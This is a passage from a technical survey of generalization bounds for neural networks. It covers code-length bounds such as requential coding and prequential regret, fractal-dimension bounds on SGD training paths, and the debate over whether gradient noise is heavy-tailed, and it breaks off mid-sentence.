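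Such a code is far too long for a useful bound because it includes everything unpredictable in the data. At 2 nats per token, 20 billion tokens take about 7 GB, whereas a billion weights stored at 32 bits each take 4 GB. Finzi and colleagues therefore estimate the information in the model alone by taking the length of the code and subtracting the number of bits required to encode the same data with the final model. The difference is the area between the loss curve and its final level.

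If the loss falls toward a limit like $k^{-\beta}$ after $k$ tokens, this area is proportional to

$$\sum_{k=1}^D(k^{-\beta}-D^{-\beta})\approx\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}D^{1-\beta}.$$

With a published estimate of $\beta=0.37$, ten times as much data adds only about four times as much information to the model. For the Pythia models, the information estimate grew roughly as $\sqrt N$. It was larger than the 4-bit code at every size tested and would become smaller only at around 20 to 30 billion weights. The estimate also provides no guarantee, because the subtraction does not produce a code that could be used to recover the model.

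### Requential coding

Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, construct a valid code that leaves out most of the unpredictable content. They train a student model on text that the student itself generates. A second model, the teacher, learns from real data and selects which of the student's samples to use. Each training step has three parts:

1. The sender and receiver use a shared random seed to generate the same numbered list of candidate batches from the student.
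2. The sender picks a candidate by a rule that makes the chosen batch a random sample from the teacher's distribution, and transmits its number.
3. Both sides train their copies of the student on that batch.

If a batch is $2^k$ times as likely under the teacher as under the student, the sender has to search roughly $2^k$ candidates, so the number takes about $k$ bits. The average over the teacher's batches is the KL divergence of the teacher $Q_t$ from the student $P_t$. The expected length of the whole code, given the models at each step, is at most

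$$\sum_t\big[\mathrm{KL}(Q_t\|P_t)+2\log_2(1+\mathrm{KL}(Q_t\|P_t))+5.21\big],$$

with the divergence in bits. When the two models agree, even a batch of half a million tokens costs only a few bits. The receiver never needs the teacher.

Nobody could run the encoder at this scale, because the number of candidates grows exponentially with the divergence, but a generalization bound depends only on the length of the code. Qiu and colleagues therefore sample batches directly from the teacher, which gives the student the same training distribution, and add up the divergences. This takes about 2.3 times as much computation as ordinary training. For a model with 100 million weights, they estimate that random variation in the code length is below 1% with 99% probability.

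Qiu and colleagues trained models with 14 million to 1 billion weights on FineWeb, a collection of web text, and measured a code length of about 1 bit per weight at 20 training tokens per weight. Compared with 4 bits per weight, this lowers the sum of $C\ln V$ and $\sqrt{2C}$ from about 2.0 to 0.64 nats. The resulting bounds are tighter than those from a hypothetical 4-bit rounding that loses no accuracy. The number of bits per weight also fell as a power of model size, so the guaranteed gap shrank as models grew. The guaranteed gap would approach zero if this trend continued indefinitely, but the trend was tested only up to 1 billion weights.

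On OpenWebText, another collection of web text, Qiu and colleagues used single characters as tokens, with $V=96$. For models trained on 2 billion characters, the bound on the loss fell from 1.51 to 1.38 nats per character as the number of weights rose from 1.7 million to 247 million. When the largest model was trained on 20 characters per weight, or 4.9 billion in total, the bound on the generalization gap was 0.26 nats. Finzi and colleagues' formula gives a bound this small only if the model's code is no longer than about 15 MB, or half a bit per weight.

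Larger models also needed fewer bits to reach the same loss. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly because decoding a larger model uses more computation. In another test, they trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens. The code kept growing, and the bound was best after about one pass. A code with a fixed number of bits per weight would not show this growth.

The guarantee covers the student, and a guarantee for a model trained in the ordinary way would need a separate argument. The code may also be longer than necessary because it includes information that the student learned early and later forgot.

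### Prequential regret

In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) try to give a rigorous meaning to the subtraction that Finzi and colleagues used. They consider image classifiers and encode only the labels. The prequential regret is $L_{\text{preq}}-\hat L$, where $L_{\text{preq}}$ is the prequential code length of the training labels and $\hat L$ is the number of bits that the final network needs to encode the same labels.

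Their main theorem concerns the trained weights $\theta$. Keep the training images $X$ fixed, redraw the labels from their true distribution and train again. This defines a distribution $T(\theta\mid X)$ over trained weights. For training with no randomness of its own, the theorem states that

$$\mathbb E[L_{\text{preq}}-\hat L]\ge\mathbb E[-\log_2T(\theta\mid X)].$$

The right side is the average length of an ideal code for the weights, so the regret is at least as large as the description length. The code is purely theoretical, because writing it down would require knowing the true distribution of the labels.

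The theorem assumes that the final network gives the training labels at least as much probability as someone who knew only the images and the final weights would. This is hard to satisfy because changing one label usually changes the weights. The weights therefore generally identify the labels, and the network would need a training loss of exactly zero to meet the assumption. Without the assumption, the inequality can fail by at most the average of $\hat L$, which is small for a network that fits its training labels closely. This bound holds because $L_{\text{preq}}$ is on average at least the entropy of the labels given the images, which is at least the description length.

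Yang and colleagues also derive a bound on the error rate on $n$ test examples, but it is always vacuous. The code depends on the training images, so the description must also specify which $m$ of the $m+n$ examples form the training set, out of $\binom{m+n}{m}$ possibilities. If a network is wrong on exactly $n$ of the $m+n$ examples, a random split puts all $n$ in the test set with probability $1/\binom{m+n}{m}$. The theorem rules out only outcomes whose probability is below $\delta/2$ times that probability, so it never rules out a test error of 100%.

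Yang and colleagues trained 540 networks on subsets of 15,000 CIFAR-10 images, varying depth, batch size and weight decay. Among those with training accuracy above 85%, the regret had a Pearson correlation of 0.92 with the generalization gap, whether they measured the gap in loss or in error rate. The rank correlations were about 0.88 (Spearman) and 0.68 (Kendall). An estimate of the mutual information between the data and the weights had Pearson correlations of only 0.25 and 0.08. For 99 networks on CIFAR-100, the regret's correlations were again above 0.9, although three badly underfitted networks had negative regret.

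The way the regret is computed makes these correlations less surprising. Each block of labels is encoded by a network that has not yet trained on it, so $L_{\text{preq}}$ is a sum of losses on unseen examples. With 40 blocks of geometrically growing size, the last block contains about an eighth of the data, and the network that encodes it has trained on all the rest. Dividing the regret by $m$ therefore gives an average held-out loss minus the final training loss, which is close to a direct measurement of the generalization gap. We should expect a high correlation even if description length had nothing to do with generalization.

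### Why training finds networks with short codes

Held-out data give a better guarantee than any of these codes. With 10,000 test examples, Hoeffding's inequality puts the true error rate at most 1.2 percentage points above the measured one, at 95% confidence. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026) derives a bound from the number of features active inside a fixed language model. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal concede that held-out data give a better guarantee than their bound, but argue that Hoeffding's inequality offers no insight into the model's structure. Code-length bounds need a similar defense, which depends on how much they explain.

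The main objection is that the bound applies only after training has found a compressible network and doesn't explain why training finds one. Zhou and colleagues call it an open question which properties of deep networks make them so compressible. Finzi and colleagues write that their argument from the loss curve "falls short of explaining why the complexity is low."

Zhou and colleagues prove that a training method that overfits cannot produce networks with short codes on average. If a network makes fewer errors on its training examples than on new ones, its errors carry information about which examples it trained on, and storing that information takes bits. A network with a long code can still generalize well, because it may contain many random weights that have no effect on its output.

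Other replies derive short codes from regularities in the loss. Finzi and colleagues estimate that the information in a model grows more slowly than the data because the loss follows a power law. They also argue that larger models tolerate coarser rounding because the loss hardly changes in most directions around the trained weights. Neither argument explains why the loss has these properties.

Zhang and Louis favor an approach based on the functions that networks compute. Let $p$ be the probability that a network with all its weights drawn at random fits the training labels. If $P$ is the distribution of random networks and $Q$ is the same distribution restricted to those that fit, then $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\ln(1/p)$. We can also interpret this as a code length, because we can fix a long list of random networks in advance and describe the first one that fits by its position, which takes about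 $\log_2(1/p)$ bits.

In this account, short codes exist because the architecture favors certain functions before training. Zhang and Louis computed the bound for two-class versions of standard image data sets and found differences that an explanation of generalization should predict. The bound rose as they corrupted more labels, and it was lowest for MNIST, higher for FashionMNIST (images of clothing), and highest for CIFAR-10, which matches the data sets' order of difficulty.

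The account still explains little about SGD. Zhang and Louis estimate $p$ with a Gaussian process, an approximation based on extremely wide networks, which leaves out how training changes a network's internal features. The bound also covers a network drawn at random from those that fit the data, so applying it to ordinary training requires assuming that SGD finds similar networks.

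## The Hausdorff dimension of a training path

Code-length bounds depend only on the final network. Şimşekli and colleagues instead bound the largest generalization gap anywhere on the training path, the set of weight vectors that SGD visits. The path of a network with 20 million weights fills very little of the 20-million-dimensional weight space, so their bound uses the path's dimension in place of the number of weights.

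### Covering numbers and two kinds of dimension

The covering number $N_r(G)$ of a set $G$ is the smallest number of balls of radius $r$ that together contain $G$. Halving the radius doubles the number of balls for a line segment and roughly quadruples it for a square. For a $D$-dimensional object, $N_r(G)$ grows like $r^{-D}$ as $r$ shrinks, and the Minkowski dimension is the exponent:

$$\dim_M G=\lim_{r\to0}\frac{\ln N_r(G)}{\ln(1/r)}.$$

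If the ratio keeps fluctuating and has no limit, the upper Minkowski dimension takes its largest limiting value.

The Cantor set has a fractional dimension. It is what remains of the interval from 0 to 1 after removing the middle third, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on forever. After $k$ rounds, $2^k$ intervals of length $3^{-k}$ remain. The number of intervals doubles each time their length shrinks by a factor of three, so the dimension is $\ln2/\ln3\approx0.63$.

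The Hausdorff dimension allows pieces of different sizes. Cover $G$ with finitely or countably many sets $A_i$ of diameter less than $r$, and add up their diameters raised to a power $s$. The $s$-dimensional Hausdorff measure is the smallest total that any such cover can approach, in the limit of small $r$:

$$\mathcal H^s(G)=\lim_{r\to0}\ \inf_{\text{covers}}\ \sum_i \mathrm{diam}(A_i)^s.$$

For $s=1$ this measure gives the length of a curve, and for $s=2$ the area of a surface, up to a constant. As $s$ increases, the measure drops from infinity to zero at one value, which is the Hausdorff dimension. For the Cantor set, the $2^k$ intervals give a total of $2^k3^{-ks}$, which goes to zero as $k$ grows when $s>\ln2/\ln3$ and equals 1 when $s=\ln2/\ln3$. The Hausdorff dimension is therefore at most $\ln2/\ln3\approx0.63$, and it equals the Minkowski dimension.

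The Hausdorff and Minkowski dimensions differ for the rational numbers between 0 and 1. These numbers are countable, so one can list them as $q_1,q_2,\dots$ and cover each $q_i$ with an interval of length $\varepsilon2^{-i}$. The sum of the lengths raised to the power $s$ is then $\varepsilon^s/(2^s-1)$, which goes to zero with $\varepsilon$ for every $s>0$, so the Hausdorff dimension is 0. The Minkowski dimension uses covering numbers, which allow only finitely many intervals, all of the same length. Any gap between these intervals would contain rational numbers, so they must cover everything from 0 to 1, and the Minkowski dimension is 1. Similarly, the points with rational coordinates in a $d$-dimensional cube have Hausdorff dimension 0 and Minkowski dimension $d$.

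The Hausdorff dimension is never larger than the Minkowski dimension. The difference matters because the generalization bound depends on the number of equal-sized balls needed to cover the path, while the theory of random processes gives Hausdorff dimensions.

### From a covering to a bound

Suppose that the loss lies between 0 and $B$, and that moving the weights by a distance $t$ changes the loss on any example by at most $Lt$. (A loss with this second property is $L$-Lipschitz.) Let $G$ be a bounded set of weight vectors, fixed before anyone sees the data. The proof has three steps:

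1. Cover $G$ with $N_r(G)$ balls of radius $r$.
2. Apply the finite-set bound to the centers of the balls. In its two-sided form, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every center has a gap of at most $B\sqrt{(\ln N_r(G)+\ln(2/\delta))/(2m)}$ in either direction.
3. Move from any $w$ in $G$ to the nearest center. This changes the expected risk by at most $Lr$ and the empirical risk by at most $Lr$, so it changes the gap by at most $2Lr$.

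Together these give

$$\sup_{w\in G}|R(w)-\hat R(w)|\le B\sqrt{\frac{\ln N_r(G)+\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}+2Lr.$$

A smaller radius reduces the last term but requires more balls. Şimşekli and colleagues choose $r=1/(L\sqrt m)$, which makes the last term $2/\sqrt m$, or about 0.009 for 50,000 examples. If $G$ has Minkowski dimension $D$, then $\ln N_r(G)$ is roughly $D\ln(1/r)=\frac D2\ln(mL^2)$. This estimate is reliable only for small $r$, so they allow for twice as much. For large enough $m$, the extra room also absorbs the term $2/\sqrt m$, and the bound becomes

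$$B\sqrt{\frac{2D\ln(mL^2)+\ln(1/\delta)}{m}}.$$

Here $D$ takes the place that the number of weights has in classical bounds.

### SGD as a random process in continuous time

Each SGD step follows the gradient of the average training loss $f$, plus noise from the random choice of batch. For small steps, one can try to approximate the path with a process in continuous time. Şimşekli and colleagues use

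$$dw=-\nabla f(w)\,dt+\Sigma_1(w)\,dB_t+\Sigma_2(w)\,dL_t^{\alpha},$$

where $w$ is the weight vector at time $t$. The first term is the pull of the gradient. In the second, $B_t$ is Brownian motion, the continuous random path that results from adding up many tiny independent Gaussian steps. In the third, $L_t^\alpha$ is a stable Lévy process, which also has independent steps but makes sudden jumps. The matrices $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$ set the size and direction of the noise at each point.

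The steps of $L^\alpha_t$ follow an $\alpha$-stable distribution. In one dimension, a symmetric $\alpha$-stable variable $X$ with scale $\sigma$ satisfies

$$\mathbb E[e^{i\omega X}]=e^{-|\sigma\omega|^\alpha},\qquad 0<\alpha\le2.$$

When $\alpha=2$, the distribution is Gaussian with variance $2\sigma^2$. For smaller $\alpha$, the chance of a value beyond $x$ falls only as $x^{-\alpha}$, and the variance is infinite. $\alpha$ is called the tail index, and it can vary between weights and between locations. Whether real gradient noise has such heavy tails is an empirical question.

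Over a time $t$, an $\alpha$-stable process typically moves a distance proportional to $t^{1/\alpha}$. If we divide the path from time 0 to time 1 into $K$ pieces of equal duration, each piece is typically about $K^{-1/\alpha}$ across, so covering the path with balls of radius $r$ takes about $K=r^{-\alpha}$ balls. The dimension is therefore $\alpha$, if the process has at least two dimensions to move in. For $r=0.01$, covering a Brownian path ($\alpha=2$) takes on the order of 10,000 balls, and covering a path with $\alpha=1.5$ takes about 1,000. Large jumps do not add to the count, because the process visits no points between the start and end of a jump.

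To handle noise that changes with location, Şimşekli and colleagues assume that the process is decomposable, meaning roughly that near some point $w_0$ it behaves like a Lévy process with fixed coefficients. If $\psi$ is that process's exponent, so that $\mathbb E[e^{i\langle\xi,L_t\rangle}]=e^{-t\psi(\xi)}$, then the path's Hausdorff dimension is at most

$$\beta=\inf\Big\{\lambda\ge0:\ \lim_{\|\xi\|\to\infty}\frac{|\psi(\xi)|}{\|\xi\|^\lambda}=0\Big\}.$$

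A purely $\alpha$-stable process has $\psi(\xi)=\|\xi\|^\alpha$, so $\beta=\alpha$. If the process has any Brownian part, $\psi$ grows like $\|\xi\|^2$ in some direction and $\beta$ is 2, however heavy the tails of the other part. Heavy tails therefore lower this bound on the dimension only if the Brownian part is absent. Şimşekli and colleagues assume it is absent when they estimate $\beta$ for trained networks, and they use the largest tail index of any layer as the estimate.

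The technical conditions for decomposability are hard to meet. They require $\nabla f$ and the noise coefficients to have $d+1$ derivatives with respect to the weights, where $d$ is the number of weights. The gradient of a ReLU network's loss jumps wherever a unit switches on or off, so it lacks even a first derivative at those points.

### The two theorems

The covering argument needs a set of weights fixed in advance, but the training path $\mathcal W_S$ depends on the training set $S$. The two theorems deal with this dependence differently, and between them they use five assumptions:

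| Assumption | Content | Job in the proof |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | The loss is between 0 and $B$ and is $L$-Lipschitz in the weights | Controls the gap at the centers and within each ball |
| H2 | The paths stay in a bounded region, and the algorithm's random choices are independent of the data | Makes the number of balls finite and allows the proof to hold the random choices fixed |
| H3 | For every training set, the path has Hausdorff dimension at most $d_H$ | Supplies the dimension in Theorem 1 |
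| H4 | Some measure gives every small ball of radius $r$ centered in the set a mass between $ar^s$ and $br^s$, for fixed positive $a$, $b$ and $s$ | Makes the Hausdorff and Minkowski dimensions equal |
| H5 | The path depends only weakly on the training data | Allows Theorem 2 to use the dimension of a single path |

Theorem 1 collects the paths for all possible training sets into one large set, $\mathcal W$. This set does not depend on which training set was drawn, so the covering argument applies to it. If there are only countably many possible examples, there are countably many paths, and the Hausdorff dimension of a countable union is the largest dimension of any member (or their supremum, if there is no largest). By H3, $\mathcal W$ then has Hausdorff dimension at most $d_H$, and by H4 its Minkowski dimension is the same. For sufficiently large $m$, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

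$$\sup_{w\in\mathcal W_S}|R(w)-\hat R(w)|\le B\sqrt{\frac{2d_H\ln(mL^2)+\ln(1/\delta)}{m}}.$$

Theorem 2 drops H3 and the countability condition, and applies H4 to each path separately. Its earlier form replaces $d_H$ with $\dim_H\mathcal W_S$, the dimension of the actual path, and $\ln(1/\delta)$ with $\ln(4M/\delta)$. The constant $M$ comes from H5 and measures how strongly the path depends on the data.

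The paper published at NeurIPS in 2020 contained errors. A revised version on the preprint server arXiv corrects an imprecision in Definition 2, which defines $d_H$, and a mistake in the statement and proof of Theorem 2. The corrected proof gives

$$\sup_{w\in\mathcal W_S}|R(w)-\hat R(w)|\le 2B\sqrt{\frac{(\dim_H\mathcal W_S+1)\ln^2(mL^2)+\ln(7M/\delta)}{m}}.$$

The squared logarithm and the added 1 allow for covering numbers that approach their limiting growth rate slowly. Both make the bound larger.

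### Where the improvement comes from

This calculation uses a loss between 0 and 1, $L=1$, 50,000 examples and 95% confidence. For Theorem 2, it also uses $M=1$, which means that the path does not depend on the data.

| Dimension | Theorem 1 | Corrected Theorem 2 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 20,000,000 | 93 | 433 |
| 2 | 0.030 | 0.169 |
| 1.5 | 0.027 | 0.154 |

Treating the path as a diffusion lowers the dimension from 20 million to 2 and the first bound from 93 to 0.030. Heavy tails with $\alpha=1.5$ lower that bound only slightly further, to 0.027. A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Şimşekli and colleagues also wrote that heavy tails seem to improve the bound by only a constant factor over a Gaussian model.

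One can check the main improvement without taking limits. Brownian motion in $d$ dimensions, with variance 1 per coordinate per unit of time, leaves a ball of radius $r$ after an average time of $r^2/d$. Covering its path for one unit of time therefore takes about $d/r^2$ balls. With 20 million weights and $r=1/\sqrt m$, this is about $10^{12}$ balls, whose natural logarithm is only 27.6. The covering argument then gives a bound of about 0.027. The bound depends on the number of weights only through this logarithm.

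This calculation is valid for a single Brownian path that is independent of the data, even though Brownian motion in three or more dimensions violates H4. A set that satisfies H4 with $s=2$ has positive two-dimensional Hausdorff measure, but a Brownian path has measure zero. The path's Hausdorff and Minkowski dimensions are still both 2, so H4 is stronger than the argument needs here. Tan, García-Redondo and colleagues (2024) describe in *On the Limitations of Fractal Dimension as a Measure of Generalization* how later work avoids H4 by using a dimension that always equals the upper Minkowski dimension.

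### A real path is a finite list

A computer takes finitely many steps, so its training path is a finite list of points, which has Hausdorff and Minkowski dimension 0. Andreeva, Dupuis and colleagues (2024), in *Topological Generalization Bounds for Discrete-Time Stochastic Optimization Algorithms*, point out that fractal bounds of this kind therefore do not apply to the algorithms people run. H4 excludes finite lists because it requires the mass of a ball to go to zero with its radius. Each point would then have zero mass, and so would the whole list. Setting the dimension to 0 in Theorem 1 anyway would give a bound of 0.0077 for a list of any length. This cannot be right, because a long enough list can contain weights whose training loss is misleading by chance.

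Connecting successive iterates with straight lines, as Şimşekli and colleagues suggest, gives a path of dimension 1 for every batch size, step size and type of noise, and only the idealized process has dimension $\alpha$.

Bounding the gap over a finite list of weight vectors does not require a dimension. With batches of 128, training for 100 epochs on CIFAR-10 takes about 39,100 steps. If the weight vectors at these steps were fixed in advance, the finite-set bound would limit the gap at all of them to 0.012, with no Lipschitz condition. The bound does not apply here because the weight vectors depend on the training data.

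The continuous model can be defended as a good enough description of SGD in practice, but a close match in the loss or the average weights would not settle the dimension, which depends on the path's structure at scales far smaller than a single step. *Adaptive Methods Are Preferable in High Privacy Settings* (2026) reports that such models closely track the optimizers they describe across several architectures, including residual networks and vision transformers, but warns that the approximation can break down at large step sizes. *Stochastic Modified Equations and Dynamics of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms I* (2018) guarantees the approximation only for sufficiently small steps.

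Şimşekli and colleagues did find an effect of $\alpha$ in a simulation. They ran stable processes in 10 dimensions for 1,000 steps, without using any data, and treated each position as the weights of a linear classifier. They then drew random training sets from 100,000 synthetic examples and measured the largest generalization gap along each path. The gap was smaller for smaller $\alpha$ at every training-set size. Every path was a list of 1,000 points, so $\alpha$ must have affected the gap through the points' positions, not their dimension.

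Several later papers work with discrete steps from the start. Hodgkinson, Simsekli and colleagues (2021), in *Generalization Bounds using Lower Tail Exponents in Stochastic Optimizers*, derive bounds from the probability that the next iterate lands very close to the current one. *Generalization Guarantees via Algorithm-dependent Rademacher Complexity* (2023) uses a version of the Minkowski dimension designed for finite sets.

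### How large the training set has to be

Theorem 1 holds only for sufficiently large $m$, and the threshold is unknown. *Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent via Localized ε-Covers* (2022) criticizes the fractal bounds for being asymptotic and for relying on assumptions that are hard to verify in practice. The first criticism is serious because the theorem loses most of its content in the limit of large $m$.

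For a fixed bounded set of weight vectors, chaining, a refinement of the covering argument that uses balls of many sizes, shows that the largest gap is at most $C/\sqrt m$. The constant $C$ depends on the number of weights, $L$ and the size of the set, but not on $m$. The bound in Theorem 1 shrinks more slowly, like $\sqrt{\ln m/m}$, so it eventually exceeds $C/\sqrt m$. For large enough $m$, the theorem's inequality is therefore true with any positive number in place of the dimension. With 20 million weights, this can require an $m$ with millions of digits. For a realistic training set, the actual number of balls at radius $1/(L\sqrt m)$ matters.

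This number is small for a single Brownian path, but Theorem 1 has to apply to $\mathcal W$, which contains the paths for all possible training sets. The theorem assumes that there are countably many possible examples. This is harmless, despite one reviewer's objection, since there are only finitely many digital images of a given size. The difficulty is that a union of many thin sets can come close to every point of the space, as the rational numbers do on the real line, while its Hausdorff dimension stays small. H4 rules this out in the limit of small balls, but it does not restrict how many balls are needed to cover $\mathcal W$ at the radius used in the bound.

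Zhang and colleagues trained a network on random labels for the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, and its generalization gap was about 0.90. H1 to H4 do not distinguish random labels from true ones. If SGD behaves like a diffusion of dimension 2, the formula in Theorem 1 gives 0.030 for this network, or 0.056 if $L$ is a million. Replacing the 0–1 loss, which is not Lipschitz, with a smooth version would not explain a discrepancy of this size.

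The number of balls needed to cover $\mathcal W$ explains this. Suppose SGD can fit all $10^{50{,}000}$ possible labelings of the images. Two networks that fit different labelings disagree on at least one image. If each has a loss near 0 on its own labels and near 1 on any other label, their weights must be at least about $1/L$ apart. A ball of radius $1/(L\sqrt m)$ is less than $0.01/L$ across, so it contains at most one of these networks. Covering $\mathcal W$ then takes at least $10^{50{,}000}$ balls, and the covering argument gives a bound above 1. For dimension 2 and $L=1$, the formula in Theorem 1 allows for only $m^2$, or 2.5 billion, balls.

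For random labels, 50,000 examples are far too few for Theorem 1. Adding more may not help, because the proof holds $\mathcal W$ fixed as $m$ grows, while $\mathcal W$ actually changes with $m$ because it contains a path for every training set of size $m$. For sets that depend on the data, Leroux and colleagues state an extra assumption that covering numbers approach their limiting growth rate uniformly in the number of examples.

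### How strongly the path depends on the data

Theorem 2 avoids the union over training sets by assuming H5. In its original form, H5 concerns any center $w$ of a ball in the cover and any $\varepsilon>0$:

$$\Pr[\text{path near }w\text{ and }|R(w)-\hat R(w)|\ge\varepsilon]\le M\,\Pr[\text{path near }w]\,\Pr[|R(w)-\hat R(w)|\ge\varepsilon].$$

Here "near" means that the path meets the ball around $w$. If the path does not depend on the data, the two events are independent and $M=1$. Training makes $M$ larger, because SGD moves toward weights with low training loss, including those whose loss is low by luck. The NeurIPS reviewers of the paper by Şimşekli and colleagues described H5 as strong, unintuitive and, in most cases, too difficult to verify. Later bounds replace H5 with a mutual-information term or, in *Stability, Complexity and Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (2025),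 with a condition on the path's stability.

$M$ is hard to compute, but the measured gap gives a lower bound on it. Let $w$ be a network that reproduces one particular random labeling of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, and suppose that SGD comes near $w$ only when the training labels match that labeling. The gap is then 0.90 whenever the path is near $w$. For a network fixed in advance, the chance that all the labels match is $10^{-50{,}000}$, so $M$ must be at least $10^{50{,}000}$. Its logarithm is about 115,000, which puts the corrected bound above 3 and makes Theorem 2 vacuous for memorized labels, as it should be.

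The same reasoning applies to the true CIFAR-10 labels, on which Zhang and colleagues' network had a gap of about 0.14. By Hoeffding's inequality, a network fixed in advance has a gap this large with probability at most $2e^{-1{,}960}$. If SGD reliably ends at networks with such a gap, $\ln M$ must be at least about 1,959. For a path of dimension 2 and $L=1$, the dimension term in the corrected theorem is 351, and the whole bound is at least 0.43. Lowering the dimension to 1.5 would reduce the bound by only about 0.01.

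## Heavy-tailed noise in stochastic gradient descent

In Şimşekli and colleagues' model, the dimension of the training path drops below 2 only if the noise in SGD has heavy tails and no Brownian part. Researchers disagree about whether real training meets this condition, partly because they use "heavy tails" to mean different things.

### Stable distributions and three kinds of heavy tail

The tail index $\alpha$ is the exponent of a power-law tail, so with $\alpha=1.5$, values ten times as large are about 32 times as rare. Under a Gaussian distribution, values ten standard deviations from the mean almost never occur.

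The $\alpha$-stable distributions get their name from what happens when one adds independent copies. The sum of $K$ copies of a symmetric stable variable $X$ has characteristic function

$$\big(e^{-|\sigma\omega|^\alpha}\big)^K=e^{-|K^{1/\alpha}\sigma\omega|^\alpha},$$

so it has the same distribution as $K^{1/\alpha}X$. A sum of 100 copies is 10 times as wide as a single copy for $\alpha=2$, 22 times for $\alpha=1.5$ and 100 times for $\alpha=1$. Averaging 100 draws therefore narrows a Gaussian to a tenth of its width but does not narrow the distribution with $\alpha=1$ at all. By the generalized central limit theorem, sums of many independent terms with a tail index below 2 approach a stable distribution, just as sums of terms with finite variance approach a Gaussian.

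In work on SGD, "heavy tails" can refer to any of the following:

- **Gradient noise** is the difference between the gradient on a random batch and the gradient on the whole training set, at given weights.
- **The long-run distribution of the weights** describes where SGD is likely to be after many steps of constant size.
- **The jumps of the approximating process** are the sudden moves in the continuous-time model of SGD.

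### Small jumps determine the dimension

Probabilists call $\beta$, the upper limit on the path's dimension in Şimşekli and colleagues' model, the Blumenthal–Getoor index. For a process without a Brownian part, it measures how numerous the small jumps are. The expected number of jumps longer than $r$ per unit of time grows roughly like $r^{-\beta}$ as $r$ shrinks to zero. The tail index describes the same count as $r$ becomes large. In a stable process the count is proportional to $r^{-\alpha}$ for every $r$, so both numbers equal $\alpha$. They can differ in other processes:

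- Remove every jump longer than 1 from a stable process with $\alpha=1.5$. The remaining process has light tails, but $\beta$ is still 1.5.
- Add two independent stable processes with indices 1.2 and 1.8. The sum has a tail index of 1.2, because the first process makes nearly all the largest jumps. Its $\beta$ is 1.8, because the second makes nearly all the smallest ones.
- Take a process that stands still except for a few jumps at random times. It visits finitely many points, so its path has dimension 0 whether the jumps are Gaussian or have infinite variance.

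In stable processes, $\beta$ falls as the tails get heavier. Şimşekli and colleagues write in their 2020 paper that this is generally true, but the examples show otherwise. Measuring $\beta$ directly would require observing arbitrarily small jumps, which is impossible in SGD because its steps have finite size. Estimating the dimension from a tail index therefore requires assuming that the noise is stable.

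### The dispute over gradient noise

The main evidence for stable noise comes from Şimşekli, Sagun and Gürbüzbalaban (2019), in *A Tail-Index Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Noise in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained fully connected networks and AlexNet on standard image data sets. To estimate $\alpha$ at a given point in training, they divided the training set into batches, computed the noise vector for each batch and joined all the coordinates into one long list. They then added the numbers in groups of $K_1$ and compared the sums $Y$ with the individual numbers $X$:

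$$\frac1{\hat\alpha}=\frac{\text{average of }\ln|Y|-\text{average of }\ln|X|}{\ln K_1}.$$

This estimator works for independent draws from one stable distribution, since a sum of $K_1$ draws is $K_1^{1/\alpha}$ times as wide as a single draw. The estimates of $\alpha$ were 1.1–1.2 for fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 and 1.0–1.1 for AlexNet, once it was wide enough to perform well. Larger batches hardly changed the estimates, although by the ordinary central limit theorem they should make the noise more Gaussian.

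Gradient noise cannot exactly follow a stable distribution with $\alpha<2$. At fixed weights, a finite training set has only finitely many possible batches, so the noise has a maximum size and a finite variance. A stable distribution could still approximate the noise well over a wide range of sizes.

A more serious problem is that the method treats all coordinates as draws from the same distribution. Suppose every coordinate has Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of 1 for a random 1% of the coordinates and 0.01 for the rest. With groups of 1,000 coordinates, the formula gives $\hat\alpha\approx1.2$, even though no coordinate has a heavy tail. Larger batches would shrink the noise in every coordinate by the same factor and leave $\hat\alpha$ unchanged. Unequal Gaussian noise would therefore explain both why the estimates are low and why they don't change with batch size.

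In *Non-Gaussianity of Stochastic Gradient Noise*, Panigrahi, Goyal and colleagues (2019) make the same criticism of the estimator and use a different test. At intervals during training, they drew 1,000 batches, projected their noise vectors onto 1,000 random directions and tested whether the projections in each direction looked Gaussian. With batches of 4,096, the noise in ResNet18 looked Gaussian throughout training. With batches of 256 it looked Gaussian only early on, and with batches of 32 it never did. They argue that the noise at batch size 32 is unlikely to be stable, because averages of stable variables are also stable, so the noise from larger batches would not look Gaussian either.

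The tests reliably rejected simulated stable noise with $\alpha$ between about 0.2 and 1.8, so their results are good evidence against the 2019 estimates. They are weaker evidence about individual weights, because a random projection adds up the noise of all the weights, and such a sum can look Gaussian even when its terms do not.

Xie, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Overlooked Structure of Stochastic Gradients*, tested the weights separately. They held a network's weights fixed, computed gradients for 5,000 batches of 100 examples and arranged them in a table with one row per weight and one column per batch. A column shows how gradients vary across weights for a single batch, while a row shows how the gradient for one weight varies from batch to batch. For a LeNet with 62,006 weights on CIFAR-10, the shares of rows and columns consistent with each distribution were:

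| Network | Data tested | Power law | Gaussian |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Untrained | Columns (across weights) | 81.8% | 0.3% |
| Untrained | Rows (across batches) | 0% | 66.8% |
| Trained | Columns (across weights) | 69.2% | 0% |
| Trained | Rows (across batches) | 0% | 56.6% |

In the SGD model, gradient noise is the variation across batches, and Xie and colleagues found no power laws in that variation. They attribute the power laws across weights to large differences in the weights' gradient variances. This largely settles the dispute, since the two sides had measured different things.

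However, the noise is not simply Gaussian. Xie and colleagues tested at the 5% significance level, so about 95% of the rows should pass if all are Gaussian, but the share that passed stayed well below that even with batches of 1,000. *Revisiting the Characteristics of Stochastic Gradient Noise and Dynamics* (2021) also finds that the noise has finite variance and attributes the departures from a Gaussian to slow convergence in the central limit theorem.

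Whether the noise is Gaussian or heavy-tailed makes little difference to the dimension bound in Theorem 1, which is only about 15% larger for Gaussian noise than for noise with a tail index of 1.5.

### How light-tailed data produce heavy-tailed weights

The weights can have heavy tails even when the gradient noise at fixed weights does not. Gürbüzbalaban, Şimşekli and Zhu (2020), in *The Heavy-Tail Phenomenon in SGD*, prove this for linear regression. Each SGD step then has the form

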